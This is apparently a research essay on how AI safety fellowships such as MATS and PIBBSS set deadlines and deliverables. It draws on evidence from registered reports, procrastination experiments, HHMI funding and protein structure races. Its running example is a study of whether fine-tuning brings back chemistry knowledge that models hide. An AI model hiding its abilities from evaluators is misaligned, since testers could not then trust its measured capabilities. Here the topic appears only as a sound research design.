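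Several of those projects were very theoretical. One fellow looked for an algorithm for updateless decision-making, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. At first the fellow could only loosely describe the properties such an algorithm should have, and the algorithm they found lacked some important ones. But working out which properties were incompatible was itself a result the fellow could present. One of the 18 fellows submitted no written work but still appears in the published list of projects.

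The reports may not be the only reason, though. The average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience than in 2022, and most fellows were finishing a doctorate or already had one. People with that much training can often find a presentable piece of a hard problem by September. A recent graduate with the same question and the same three reports might end up like Alice, or might see the first due date and choose Bob's project instead.

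## The case for judging the plan and the reasoning instead of the result

A recent graduate might be more willing to take on Alice's question if they could use the last of PIBBSS's three reports to explain why the project failed and still get credit for good work. A middle position in the dispute, based on this idea, keeps the dates but changes what fellows must show on them. The table applies this position to a 12-week program, with invented dates.

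| Due at the end of | What the fellow shows | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | Notes on quick experiments and anything surprising | Whether the fellow is learning fast enough |
| Week 4 | A question, a method and the conditions for stopping | Whether the method could answer the question either way |
| Week 8 | A revised plan, with a reason for each change | Whether the evidence justifies the changes |
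| Week 12 | The result, or an account of why the project ended | Whether the conclusion fits what the fellow did |

A fellow who tends to put off writing still has to produce something every few weeks, but can do well at every deadline without a positive result.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

The most developed version of this approach is the registered report, a format used by scientific journals. Researchers submit their question, hypotheses and method before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better comparison, and the journal then decides whether to publish. The researchers run the study and write up whatever they find. Reviewers check at the end that the researchers followed the plan, but they can't reject the paper for a disappointing result.

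Judging the plan would let the fellow who studies hidden chemistry knowledge fix problems earlier. A reviewer who reads the plan in week 4 and sees that it has no control model can ask for one, which might take the fellow two days to add. If nobody notices until week 12, the audience can only lower the score.

The fellow would also have some protection if the method failed. Suppose fine-tuning restores only 15% of the lost score in all three models. A team that tests models before release might be relying on fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities, and it would want to know that the method can leave most of an ability hidden, even though on a poster the result looks like a failed project. Reviewers who had already agreed that the question mattered would have little reason to mark the fellow down for the answer.

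### What happened in psychology

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, published by November 2018, with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The margin of error on this 52-point gap is about 12 points, so chance can't explain it.

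The 96% looks suspicious even without the comparison. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that it doesn't fit with the field's notoriously low statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If p is the share of hypotheses that are true, w is the power, and a false hypothesis still passes the test 5% of the time, then:

share of positive results = p × w + (1 − p) × 0.05

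With 50% power, researchers whose hypotheses were all true would get positive results only half the time. To reach 96%, they would have to leave out many negative results, or change the analysis or the hypothesis after seeing the data. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, also concludes that the literature favors positive findings, citing large replication projects and the prevalence of questionable research practices. The 44% is easier to believe because it is what the formula gives if the power is 80% and about half the hypotheses are true.

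However, nobody assigned these researchers to a format at random, and they may have chosen registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted, such as a famous finding they wanted to check. If 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers were true, the power was again 80%, and researchers published everything, 72.5% of the results would be positive. Under these assumptions, differences in the hypotheses could explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Scheel and colleagues discuss several explanations and consider a reduction in publication bias or in false positives a plausible factor.

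A low share of positive results also doesn't prove that the research was good, since bad hypotheses would lower it too. The format could plausibly make findings more credible, as *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021) points out, but it is harder to show that it does. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) found relatively little evidence on whether the format was reducing bias as intended, and set out to build a database of registered reports and closely matched ordinary papers. Matching removes some differences between the two groups, but researchers who volunteer to have their methods approved in advance may be more careful, and that is hard to correct for with a database.

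Reviewers would also have no way of knowing whether an AI safety fellow had already seen the results before submitting a plan. A fellow can sometimes run a small experiment in an afternoon, whereas a psychologist often needs weeks to recruit participants. To address this, the fellow could explore with one set of models and register a test on another set that nobody on the project has used.

### Exploring before a plan is due

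A fellow who doesn't have a hypothesis yet has nothing to register. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this is normal early in a project. In *How I think about my research process*, he divides research into four stages. During ideation, a researcher chooses a problem, often with a mentor's help. During exploration, they run many quick experiments to gain information and find out which questions are worth asking. During understanding, they test a specific hypothesis until they are convinced it is true or false. During distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims, strengthen the evidence enough to persuade a skeptic, and write up the results.

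Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are still exploring but believe they should already be testing something. They feel bad about having no clear next step, even though they don't need one yet. A plan that requires a hypothesis in week 2 could make this worse, or lead a fellow to invent a hypothesis just to fill in the form.

Nanda's standard for exploration is how much the researcher learns per unit of time. He advises keeping a document of particularly interesting results, which a mentor could use to see whether a fellow has learned anything lately. In *My research process*, he recommends being ruthless about dropping less promising directions, but warns that people who switch all the time learn nothing.

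Nanda agrees with both sides of the dispute about writing. He typically recommends that his fellows start writing up their results a month before a conference deadline, because writing exposes holes in the argument and missing experiments. But he warns that people who aim for a conference paper from the start may choose impressive-looking questions over important ones, and evidence that will please reviewers over evidence that would establish the truth.

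Nanda's own program puts exploration before the main 12 weeks. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* describes the plan for the round that began in September 2025. About 32 people would spend five weeks online, the first three preparing part-time in whatever way they liked and the last two working full-time in pairs on a research sprint. The eight or so with the best sprint projects would go on to write papers in Berkeley. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced another five-week exploration phase for February and March 2026.

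Participants can spend the first three weeks without a hypothesis, but the pressure to show results returns in the sprint, when about three quarters of them will lose their chance of a place. Nanda acknowledges that some people find the competition very stressful. A pair with a careful negative result may well worry about losing to a pair with a striking positive one. His criteria for the earlier application task should favor the careful pair, since he values skepticism and looks for evidence both for and against a hypothesis. In the previous round, Nanda still helped eight to ten of those who didn't advance write papers based on their sprint projects, and five found other mentors at MATS.

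Nanda says all his recent fellows have published in leading machine learning venues. So fellows can explore early and still publish later, but this isn't evidence that the exploration helped, because he chooses them from people who have already done well at two research tasks. The arrangement also takes five extra weeks, which a nine-week program could hardly spare.

### Negative results and abandoned projects

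A program that encourages exploration has to accept reports about dead ends. Above all, such a report should make clear whether the idea failed or the fellow never managed to test it. In the chemistry example, the check in week 7 separates these cases. When fine-tuning doesn't bring back the models' knowledge, the fellow learns something about fine-tuning only if the models were hiding that knowledge.

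A report on an abandoned project should also give the evidence that made the fellow stop and explain what would have to change for the question to be worth reopening. For example, a better open model might be enough. Someone with the same idea should be able to read the report in ten minutes and decide whether to try it.

It helps to choose the conditions for stopping before the fellow has put two months into the project. In August 2026, MATS announced a Residency that supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months. Applicants to its track for people founding new research agendas or organizations must submit a plan for their first 90 days and say what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project.

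Another track offers long-term research posts, and MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* rules out an "arbitrary cadence of writing" that might distract researchers. Residents on every track still have a progress review about every 12 weeks. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* accepts that results may differ from expectations, but promises that every resident will leave with work others can review. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no outcomes yet. MATS gives this freedom to people with a track record and keeps the plan and poster for newcomers, perhaps because it thinks newcomers need firmer structure.

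Most projects change course rather than stop, and a program can set dates for those changes too. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined how closely psychologists followed their publicly registered plans. They note that following the plan is not always possible or even desirable. Changes are dangerous when researchers don't disclose them, because many readers won't check the original plan.

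In a fellowship, one page at the midpoint would be enough for the fellow to list each change to the plan, the reason for it, and whether they had already seen the results when they made it. Using 10,000 correct answers instead of 1,000 is just a better design if the chemistry fellow decides on it before the main experiment. If the method has already failed with 1,000, the change makes it a second attempt, and readers should know about the failed one.

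### What PIBBSS fellows deliver

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence or PrincInt, has used a version of this with people new to AI safety. In 2023, fellows' reports covered their goal, plan, theory of change and progress. They also included a pre-mortem, in which a fellow imagines that the project has failed and works out why. The organizers gave feedback on drafts. They could have learned a lot about a fellow's judgment by comparing the pre-mortem from June with what had gone wrong by September, even if the project came to little.

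The 2023 projects Nora and Dusan list vary, and some have mixed results. One fellow published a proposal for using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Another used simulations to test singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why trained models work on new data. The simulations matched the theory's predictions in some cases and seemed to conflict with them in others. About 170 people visited the symposium, so results like these had an audience.

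Some negative findings may never have been written up. In the final survey, one fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over directly to the study of AI models, and that some might not be useful at all. A closing report could record which methods those were, which could save another neuroscientist months.

PIBBSS had no such reports in 2022, and it says much of that year's research was still unpublished when its organizers reviewed the fellowship. To compare the two years fairly, they would have to count publications the same number of months after each program ended and account for the 2023 fellows being more experienced.

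PIBBSS lists 12 projects from 2024, 11 of them with a recorded talk. It also links to one full paper, two LessWrong posts and a published work in progress. The project without a talk was background research by a journalist preparing to write about AI safety, who apparently did not have to produce a conventional result. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome of their projects gave it at least 7 out of 10.

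None of the 12 descriptions covers a failed or abandoned project. Perhaps all the projects went reasonably well, or the organizers preferred to describe the successful parts in a public summary. The organizers also listed "more publication-ready research outputs" as an improvement on 2023. PIBBSS has therefore changed what fellows write during the program more clearly than what counts as success at the end.

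### Who would review the plans

Thorough reviewing takes a lot of time. Suppose 80 fellows each have two specialist reviewers, who each spend two hours on the plan and one on the final report. That comes to 480 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. Mentors could do it faster, but they often helped design the project and would be judging their own ideas. A program could reserve this kind of review for fellows with a hypothesis to test. Reviewing 25 of the 80 would take 150 hours.

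Reviewers who know less about the subject would be easier to find, but they might mostly reward good writing. At MATS, plan grades have barely predicted mentors' ratings or publications. Moving every reward from the result to the plan would make that weakness matter more and give fellows less reason to work hard once their plans had passed.

### When employers still want results

A journal that accepts a registered report promises to publish it whatever the results, and its authors can put the publication on their CVs. A fellowship can promise a good evaluation, but it can't make an employer care about it.

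In the earlier example of the safe and open projects, the fellow chose the safe one if the personal benefit of having a result was more than 1.6. Suppose that benefit is 3, with 1 coming from the program and 2 from employers. If the program starts giving its share for a good plan instead of a result, the fellow can earn that share with either project. The fellow still picks the safe project, which is worth 1.8 + (0.9 × 2) + 1 = 4.6, over the open one, which is worth 3.0 + (0.15 × 2) + 1 = 4.3. If the program and employers each provide 1.5, the open project is worth slightly more, at about 4.73 compared with 4.65.

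Judging the plan changes fellows' choices only if the program controls enough of what they want. For many fellows, the most valuable thing it controls is the extension. A program would probably do more to encourage open projects by promising in week 4 to judge extension applications on the plan and the reasoning than by changing how it scores posters.

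## Do fixed deadlines get more projects finished?

A program that judges plans instead of results still has to decide how many due dates to set. To test the claim that fixed deadlines get more projects finished, economists and psychologists have given people a tedious job, several weeks to do it and different deadlines. The best-known early experiment favored deadlines, but most later ones haven't.

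### An experiment that did not replicate

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Ariely and Wertenbroch gave participants three weeks to proofread three texts. The texts were meaningless, computer-generated postmodern prose with deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes. Participants earned 10 cents for each mistake they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late.

One group had evenly spaced due dates, another chose its own, and a third had only a final deadline. The group with evenly spaced dates did best, and the one with only a final deadline did worst. People with stricter dates also spent longer on the texts and liked them less.

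Ariely and Wertenbroch also studied a 14-week course in which students had to hand in three papers and lost 1% of the grade for each day of delay. Some students had evenly spaced deadlines and others chose their own. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, point out that the groups differed only in their final grades, which included other work, and not significantly on the papers themselves.

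The same two economists later repeated the proofreading study with 124 people, doubling both the pay and the penalties (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025, *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*). They found no significant effect of deadlines on the number of mistakes found, the days late or the payment. For each outcome, they compared the differences between groups with the differences within them. The ratios were 0.18, 0.35 and 0.22, and a ratio has to exceed about 3.07 to be significant. *Psychological Science* published the replication in July 2026.

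Many participants never finished, whereas everyone in the original study seems to have done so. The group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the most, but that was only 52% of its texts. The difference between the groups in texts submitted was not significant.

Carelessness in the new experiment doesn't seem to explain the failed replication. People who spent more time on a text found more mistakes, about 16 more per extra hour, and those who did well on one text did well on the others. Hyndman and Bisin had also run nearly the same experiment on 120 other people in 2024 and got much the same result.

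There are still reasons for caution. Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct the study because Ariely no longer had the original instructions, and they ran it on a website instead of on paper. They had also published evidence against deadlines before. But if evenly spaced dates help only under the exact conditions of the original study, a fellowship can't rely on them.

### Fewer students finished with weekly targets

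Other experiments suggest that strict interim deadlines can do harm. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) offered 74 students in California $95 to study for 75 hours in a monitored library room within five weeks. About half also had to reach 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second, and so on, and lost the whole $95 if they missed a weekly target.

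Of the 38 students with weekly targets, 15 finished (39%), compared with 22 of the 36 without them (61%). With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from roughly zero to 44 percentage points in favor of no targets. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the targets did harm, but fairly good evidence that they did not help much. The published version, *Field and online experiments on self-control* (2011), again concludes that interim deadlines lowered completion.

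Nine students with weekly targets never logged an hour, compared with two students without them. Among those who did start, 52% of students with targets finished, compared with 65% of those without. The targets may have discouraged students by making them feel they had five chances to fail.

The targets also disqualified people who could have caught up. Burger and colleagues found that 14 students in the group without targets would have met them anyway. Another eight in that group fell behind the targets' pace but still finished.

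Bisin and Hyndman found something similar with a shorter task. They gave 197 students two weeks to put three long lists of random letters in alphabetical order, for $15 a list. Students without interim deadlines finished 47% of the lists, those with evenly spaced deadlines finished 41%, and those who could choose their own deadlines finished 37%. Only the gap between 47% and 37% was statistically significant.

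The timing explains part of this. Evenly spaced deadlines got students to finish some lists earlier. They finished many just before each deadline, and on each of the first two lists, they were level with or ahead of the other students at the deadline. But the deadlines also prevented some late work, while students without interim deadlines kept finishing lists and eventually overtook them.

### Why waiting can be sensible

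A strict deadline can lower completion even among people who never procrastinate. Suppose a job takes 6 hours in a quiet week and 12 in a busy one, and the person thinks it is worth up to 10. If half of all weeks are quiet, and one week tells you nothing about the next, the chance of finishing within n weeks is:

1 − 0.5ⁿ

The chance of at least one quiet week is 50% with one week, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. An earlier deadline takes away some of the quiet weeks. For a fellow, a quiet week might be one when the code finally works or the mentor is back from a conference.

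The present-bias model can favor deadlines because people who procrastinate may waste the quiet weeks. Bisin and Hyndman estimated from their data that, when students had one list to do, those with this bias gave future rewards only 23% of the weight they would otherwise have had. When students had three lists, the estimates showed no bias. The economists think a series of similar jobs leads people to plan their time.

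A fellow usually has one large paper to write, which is closer to the single list. For that task, Bisin and Hyndman let students choose their own deadline but never tested an imposed one, so the case that matters most for fellowships remains open. The 23% figure exaggerates the bias because some students tried to finish and failed. When the economists counted attempts instead of finished lists, the figure rose to 62%.

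Many students were too optimistic about how much they would finish, and fellows probably make the same mistake. In *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies* (Brauer, 2021), a group of researchers logged 559 tasks they planned to do. Coding and writing took about one and a half times as long as expected, and senior researchers were not necessarily better at predicting how long tasks would take. Tasks with deadlines were much more likely to get done quickly, but the deadlines were not randomly assigned, and people may set them mainly for tasks that are already urgent.

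### How far proofreading resembles research

The proofreading job in the original study was very small. Even the group that worked longest spent an average of 84 minutes on all three texts combined, while a full-time fellow works about 480 hours in 12 weeks. The hardest part of proofreading is probably sitting down to do it, and a reminder or a due date can help with that. But a research fellow may sit down every day and still not know what to do next.

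Proofreading also has no dead ends, because finding the mistakes on page 8 doesn't depend on finding those on page 3. A participant who runs out of time can hand in half the mistakes and get half the money, but a fellow who finds in week 7 that the models never learned to hide their knowledge may have to redo most of the experiment. Studying for 75 hours is closer in length to a research project, but every hour in the library counted, whether or not the student learned anything.

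The penalties differ too. Burger and colleagues took away the whole reward, Bisin and Hyndman refused late work, and Ariely and Wertenbroch charged a small daily fine. Fellowships usually penalize lateness lightly, as the fine did. At MATS, a fellow whose experiment is late can still present. The harm from strict deadlines may therefore not carry over to fellowships, although a milestone is stricter than it looks if it helps decide whether a fellow gets a program extension.

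Evidence from university courses gives deadlines more support. *Reducing Procrastination on Programming Assignments via Optional Early Feedback* (2025) describes a third-year course in which Shaffer and Kazerouni added early deadlines worth at most 10% of a project's grade. Fewer students submitted late, and project grades rose. In an introductory course, meeting an early deadline earned no marks but let students see how many automated tests their code passed, and many submitted early.

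A programming project resembles a fellow's work more than proofreading does, because it takes planning and debugging. The students in the introductory course also got something useful for being early. If the benefit of an early date comes mostly from feedback, MATS got little of that benefit from the 2024 research plan, because the graders' comments weren't due until the end of the program.

Evidence from online courses is mixed. *Effects of Deadline Conditions on Learners of Different Procrastination Tendencies* compared three classes, each randomly assigned a different kind of deadline. The class with flexible deadlines did best in the final exam, followed by the one with frequent deadlines and then the one that set its own. But only one class had each kind of deadline, so the class that did best may simply have had better students.

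Asking people to make a plan doesn't reliably get them to finish either. Andor, Fels and colleagues (2018) prompted students in online courses to plan their work and found no overall effect on completion, with a likely range from −7% to 3%, but completion rose by 19% in one course. Responding to a prompt takes much less thought than writing a research plan, so this is weak evidence about whether a research plan improves a project.

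Patterson (2018) had more success by changing how students spent each day. Students who could commit in advance to limits on distracting internet use were 40% more likely to complete an online course. Reminders and a tool for blocking distractions made no detectable difference. Fellows who work full-time in an office with their peers may already get much of this benefit.

### A final project with a fixed date

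The closest test on a longer project comes from technical colleges in Israel, where students have to complete a practical project and defend it before examiners to graduate. The project was the main obstacle to graduating. According to a 2016 estimate, 49% of students completed their courses, and only 63% of those qualified for a diploma, or about 31% of everyone who enrolled.

The registration *How do pre-set deadlines and reminders affect graduation rates and performance* (2021), by Gershoni and Stryjan, describes a trial with 4,900 students in 89 departments. The researchers paired similar departments and randomly chose which would get fixed dates. Students in 46 departments had a recommended date for their project proposal, a fixed date for the defense, and text messages to remind and encourage them. The other 43 departments kept their usual system and held a defense whenever at least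 ten students were ready.

*Do Deadlines Affect Project Completion?* (Gershoni and Stryjan, 2023) found that the intervention had no effect on either defenses or graduation. *Increasing Successful Completion of Practical Engineering Diploma Programs* (Gershoni, 2021), which gave the first results, had reported that it raised the chance of completing the project within six months of final exams by about 30%.

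One possible explanation is that the fixed date led students to finish sooner and the others later caught up, as in the experiment with the lists. Another is that the 2023 analysis compared how results changed over time in the two sets of departments, which corrects for differences that existed before the trial. If the departments with fixed dates already had better graduation rates, a simple comparison would have made that difference look like an effect of the dates.

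Gershoni and Stryjan also considered whether students had problems that a deadline couldn't solve, such as academic difficulties or doubts about the value of the diploma. The deadline had no effect even on students without these problems. This is the strongest evidence against the supporters' claim, because the project was real, the trial was large and the researchers assigned the deadlines at random. Still, a student who needs a diploma and has other courses to pass is in a different position from a fellow with a stipend and an office for 12 weeks.

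The trial also combined dates with text messages, so even a positive result could not have shown which of them worked. The same problem would arise if a doctoral program introduced milestones together with better funding or closer supervision, because those other changes alone might explain why more students finished.

### What fellowships count as finished

No fellowship has published a comparable trial. Several do report how many fellows finish or publish something, but they count different things.

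| Program | Result | Out of | Time allowed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 65% published work from the fellowship | Apparently all fellows since early 2025, more than 200 | Four months, plus any time since | Anthropic |
| MATS, first four programs | 68% published safety research | 72 survey respondents | From under a year to about two years after the program | Alumni, in a MATS survey |
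| MATS, seventh cohort | 77% published at least once | 73 fellows | Until about May 2026, over a year after the program | MATS |
| Pivotal | Most complete a paper or report of 10–20 pages | Not stated | Nine weeks, apparently | Pivotal |
| SPAR | Most projects lead to a paper or preprint | Projects, not people; number not stated | Not stated | SPAR |

LASR Labs requires every team to submit a paper, but that doesn't show how many teams finish one. All but one of the 2023 PIBBSS fellows submitted written work, though a report for the organizers is much easier to finish than a published paper.

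Anthropic's 65% figure could understate how many fellows eventually publish. Suppose 40 of 200 fellows joined too recently to have published anything. If 130 of the other 160 have published, that is 65% of all fellows but 81% of those who have had time to publish. However, fellows who worked together may each count the same paper, so 130 published fellows could have produced far fewer than 130 papers.

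Only 72 of about 157 alumni replied to the MATS survey, and 49 of those 72 had published. If none of the other 85 had published, the true share would be 31%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%. The true share is probably somewhere in the middle, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much. The survey also counted LessWrong posts as publications, though a fellow can write one in a few days.

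### Why the deadline can't take the credit

Even a perfect count of finished projects would not show what the deadlines contributed, because programs with many applicants can select people who are likely to finish anyway. If 60% of the people a program admits would have published without it, and 70% publish with it, the program as a whole has raised the publication rate by 10 percentage points. The deadlines account for only some of that increase, or possibly none.

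Mentors probably do more than deadlines to get projects finished. Anthropic fellows start from their mentors' ideas and get about $15,000 a month for computing. In the survey of MATS alumni, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. A fellow with a well-chosen question, enough computing power and somebody to ask for help has a good chance of finishing, even without a due date in week 5.

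Extensions make the figures even harder to interpret. Most MATS fellows continue after the main program, so many of the publications in the table probably come from work done months after the closing symposium. The symposium may have kept these projects moving, but the extra six months may have done more.

In the MATS alumni survey, 10% said the program had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the publication much better. These answers fit a program that mostly helps people finish sooner, but respondents were judging all of MATS, not just its deadlines.

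Comparing programs doesn't help much either. Anthropic announces no interim milestones, yet most of its fellows publish, which suggests that a strong fellow with a good mentor can do without milestones. But Anthropic's mentors may set their own dates, and its fellows have four months, so we can't use the comparison to predict what would happen if MATS dropped the research plan.

### A trial of interim dates

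A program could find out by varying the dates within a cohort. All fellows would have the same stipend, mentoring hours and final date. Fellows in half of the mentors' groups, chosen at random, would have to submit early results in week 5 and a full draft in week 9. Fellows in the other groups could ask for the same templates and feedback whenever they chose, so the trial would test the effect of the dates rather than of extra help.

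Assigning whole mentor groups is better than assigning individual fellows, because fellows with the same mentor talk to each other and may share a paper. The program could first pair similar groups, as in the Israeli trial. For example, it could pair two groups that do experiments on language models and whose fellows have published about equally often.

Readers who don't know which group a fellow was in would check whether each project has a complete account of its question, method and result, even if the result is negative. They would check on the last day and again a year later. If deadlines only make fellows finish sooner, the difference between the groups should shrink by the second check. Projects of fellows who drop out would count as unfinished, since excluding them would hide the kind of discouragement that Burger and colleagues found.

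The number of fellows needed depends on how large an effect the program wants to be able to detect. If p₁ is the share who finish without interim dates and p₂ the share who finish with them, each half of the trial needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Fellows in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than an independent one would. With three fellows per group and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the total sample has to be 1 + (2 × 0.2) = 1.4 times as large. The table assumes that 60% would finish without interim dates.

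| Share finishing with interim dates | Fellows needed if independent | Fellows needed in groups of three | Cohorts of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 710 | 990 | 9 |
| 75% | 300 | 420 | 4 |
| 80% | 160 | 220 | 2 |

One cohort of 120 could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 86%, which would be a surprisingly large effect for two due dates. A program with three cohorts a year could detect a rise to 75% in a little over a year, or sooner if other programs joined. Hyndman and Bisin calculated that they needed at most 105 people, but they based this on the large effects in the original study. A fellowship should instead base its sample size on the smallest improvement that would make the dates worth keeping.

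The main practical difficulty is that mentors may set their own dates. If half of the mentors in the group without fixed dates did so, and their dates worked as well as the fixed ones, a 15-point difference would shrink to 7.5 points. The trial would then need about 1,600 fellows instead of 420. The organizers would have to ask mentors beforehand to let fellows set the dates, and record which mentors complied.

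## Do fixed deliverables change what is studied, and how well?

If interim deadlines raised the share of fellows who finish, part of the increase might come from fellows choosing easier projects. A program would therefore also need to know what its fellows studied and how carefully they worked. Economists have examined both among professional biologists, who work toward grant renewals and publications over years instead of weeks.

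### Patient funding and riskier biology

In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail, and advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced good data in time.

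Most scientists might not take that gamble. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether more of them do when their funder is more patient. NIH grants typically run for three to five years and pay for a specific project with defined deliverables, and a scientist whose project fails has trouble getting a renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, usually appoints scientists for five years, gives them detailed feedback, and lets them switch projects when an idea isn't working. If it ends an appointment, it keeps funding the scientist for another two years.

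The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared how these scientists' output changed with how output changed among winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom still needed NIH grants. After they left out people with no close counterpart in the other group, 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners remained. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records looked most like those of HHMI scientists.

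| Type of paper | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the 5% most cited of their year | +55% |
| Among the 1% most cited of their year | +97% |
| Less cited than any of the scientist's earlier papers | +35% |

The additional flops in the last row seem to be weak evidence of riskier bets, although Azoulay and colleagues interpret them that way. A scientist who publishes 39% more papers would have about 39% more flops without taking any more risk. This comparison is rough, because the estimate for flops comes from a simpler comparison than the other estimates. The change in subject matter is better evidence. HHMI scientists moved to newer topics, and the keywords of their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier ones.

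HHMI scientists also had generous research budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The judges may have noticed promise that no statistical adjustment can capture. HHMI also differs from the NIH in so many ways that the study can't isolate the effect of fixed deliverables. A fellowship that only dropped its research plan would be copying one small part of what HHMI does.

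The timing also makes this result harder to apply to fellowships. The two groups had similar output for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists' output was higher only after four or five. If exploration takes that long to improve the work of experienced scientists with their own laboratories, removing a fellowship's deliverables would probably not lead to better papers by week 12, or even by the end of a one-year extension. An organizer who judged the change after one cohort might well conclude that it had failed.

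HHMI's first review is a more practical comparison. It ended 15.5% of appointments, close to the roughly 20% of applicants whom MATS turns down for an extension. Scientists with more papers or more highly cited papers were not detectably more likely to pass the first review, but such achievements clearly helped at the second. HHMI scientists thought the first reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had started something uncertain. Only about 11 people lost their appointments at the first review, so the economists could easily have missed a moderate effect of early success.

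MATS could run the same check on its own records by comparing extension decisions for fellows who had a positive result by week 12 with those for fellows whose experiments were sound but failed. If the two groups received extensions at about the same rate, MATS could tell the next cohort so before they choose their projects. If the second group received them much less often, fellows who play it safe are right that doing so improves their chances of an extension.

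### What racing does to quality

Citations are a poor measure of research quality, since a careless paper on a popular topic can get many. The best evidence on quality comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of competition to publish first.

Their model describes how researchers decide when to stop working on a paper and submit it. Suppose a paper would be worth 10 to the team members' careers if submitted today and 12 after another month of checks, but only 6 if a rival publishes during that month. If the probability of that is p, waiting is worth 12 − 6p, so the team should wait only if p is below one third. Since important questions attract the most rivals, the model predicts that researchers will rush their work on those questions the most and that this work will be the lowest in quality.

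Hill and Stein tested this on more than 16,000 entries in the Protein Data Bank, a public database of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The database suits the question unusually well because technical measures show how closely each structure fits the experimental data, regardless of interest in the protein. To rank structures by importance, they predicted each one's citations from facts a researcher could have known before starting, such as how many papers already existed on the protein.

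Structures near the top of this ranking (90th percentile) were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom (10th percentile). Researchers finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to work on. To account for this, Hill and Stein compared other researchers with publicly funded groups whose mission is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for everyone else, so they had much less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on important structures than on unimportant ones. With these groups as the baseline, competition shortened the work on important structures by over four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

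Later researchers often redid the same structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but each repeat usually required a new experiment costing around $120,000. Rerunning a fellow's experiment on a small open model should cost far less if the fellow has released the code, though it will only happen if someone thinks the result is worth checking.

### From a race to a deadline

A fellow who presents at a symposium isn't in a race of this kind, because the whole cohort presents on the same date and nobody's poster loses value if another fellow finishes first. Hill and Stein also expect their result only in fields where researchers agree on which questions matter, finishing second is a serious disadvantage, and quality comes more from steady work than from sudden breakthroughs. All three conditions may hold for a team testing a popular method on the newest models, but probably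 none hold for a fellow working on an unusual question in decision theory.

Even in structural biology, losing a race to publish first does less harm than many people fear. *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they got less attention. A mentor could usefully tell this to a beginner who wants to skip the controls because another group has posted something similar.

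The basic tradeoff between quality and time does carry over. Even without rivals, a fixed program length can reproduce the pattern that Hill and Stein found. Suppose a team has nine weeks for experiments. A modest project that needs eight weeks leaves one week to repeat the main result, while an ambitious project that needs 12 has to drop a quarter of its planned experiments. If ambitious questions tend to be the important ones, a program with one deadline for everybody will get its weakest evidence on them.

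This is a reason to narrow the question early. A team that notices the problem in week 2 can drop one of its models and study the others properly. If it doesn't notice until week 10, it will probably drop the checks instead, because they are the work that is left.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment on how researchers say they would respond to time pressure. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Half read that they were very likely to have a rival, and half that they were very unlikely to. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. But the first group scored only 3.4% lower when asked about six kinds of care they might take, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code.

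It is hard to believe that people can finish in a third less time while taking almost as much care. They might work longer hours, but they may also have given the answer expected of a careful scientist, a risk that Hill and Stein acknowledge. So a mentor is unlikely to learn much by asking fellows whether a deadline made them less careful, and would learn more by checking how many times they ran the main experiment.

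The two economists repeated the survey with 8,237 researchers in fields from ecology to optics. Competition shortened the expected time in every field and lowered the score for care in nearly all of them. The sample did not include machine learning, and only about 8% of the people they contacted completed the survey.

### Measuring the effect of a conference date

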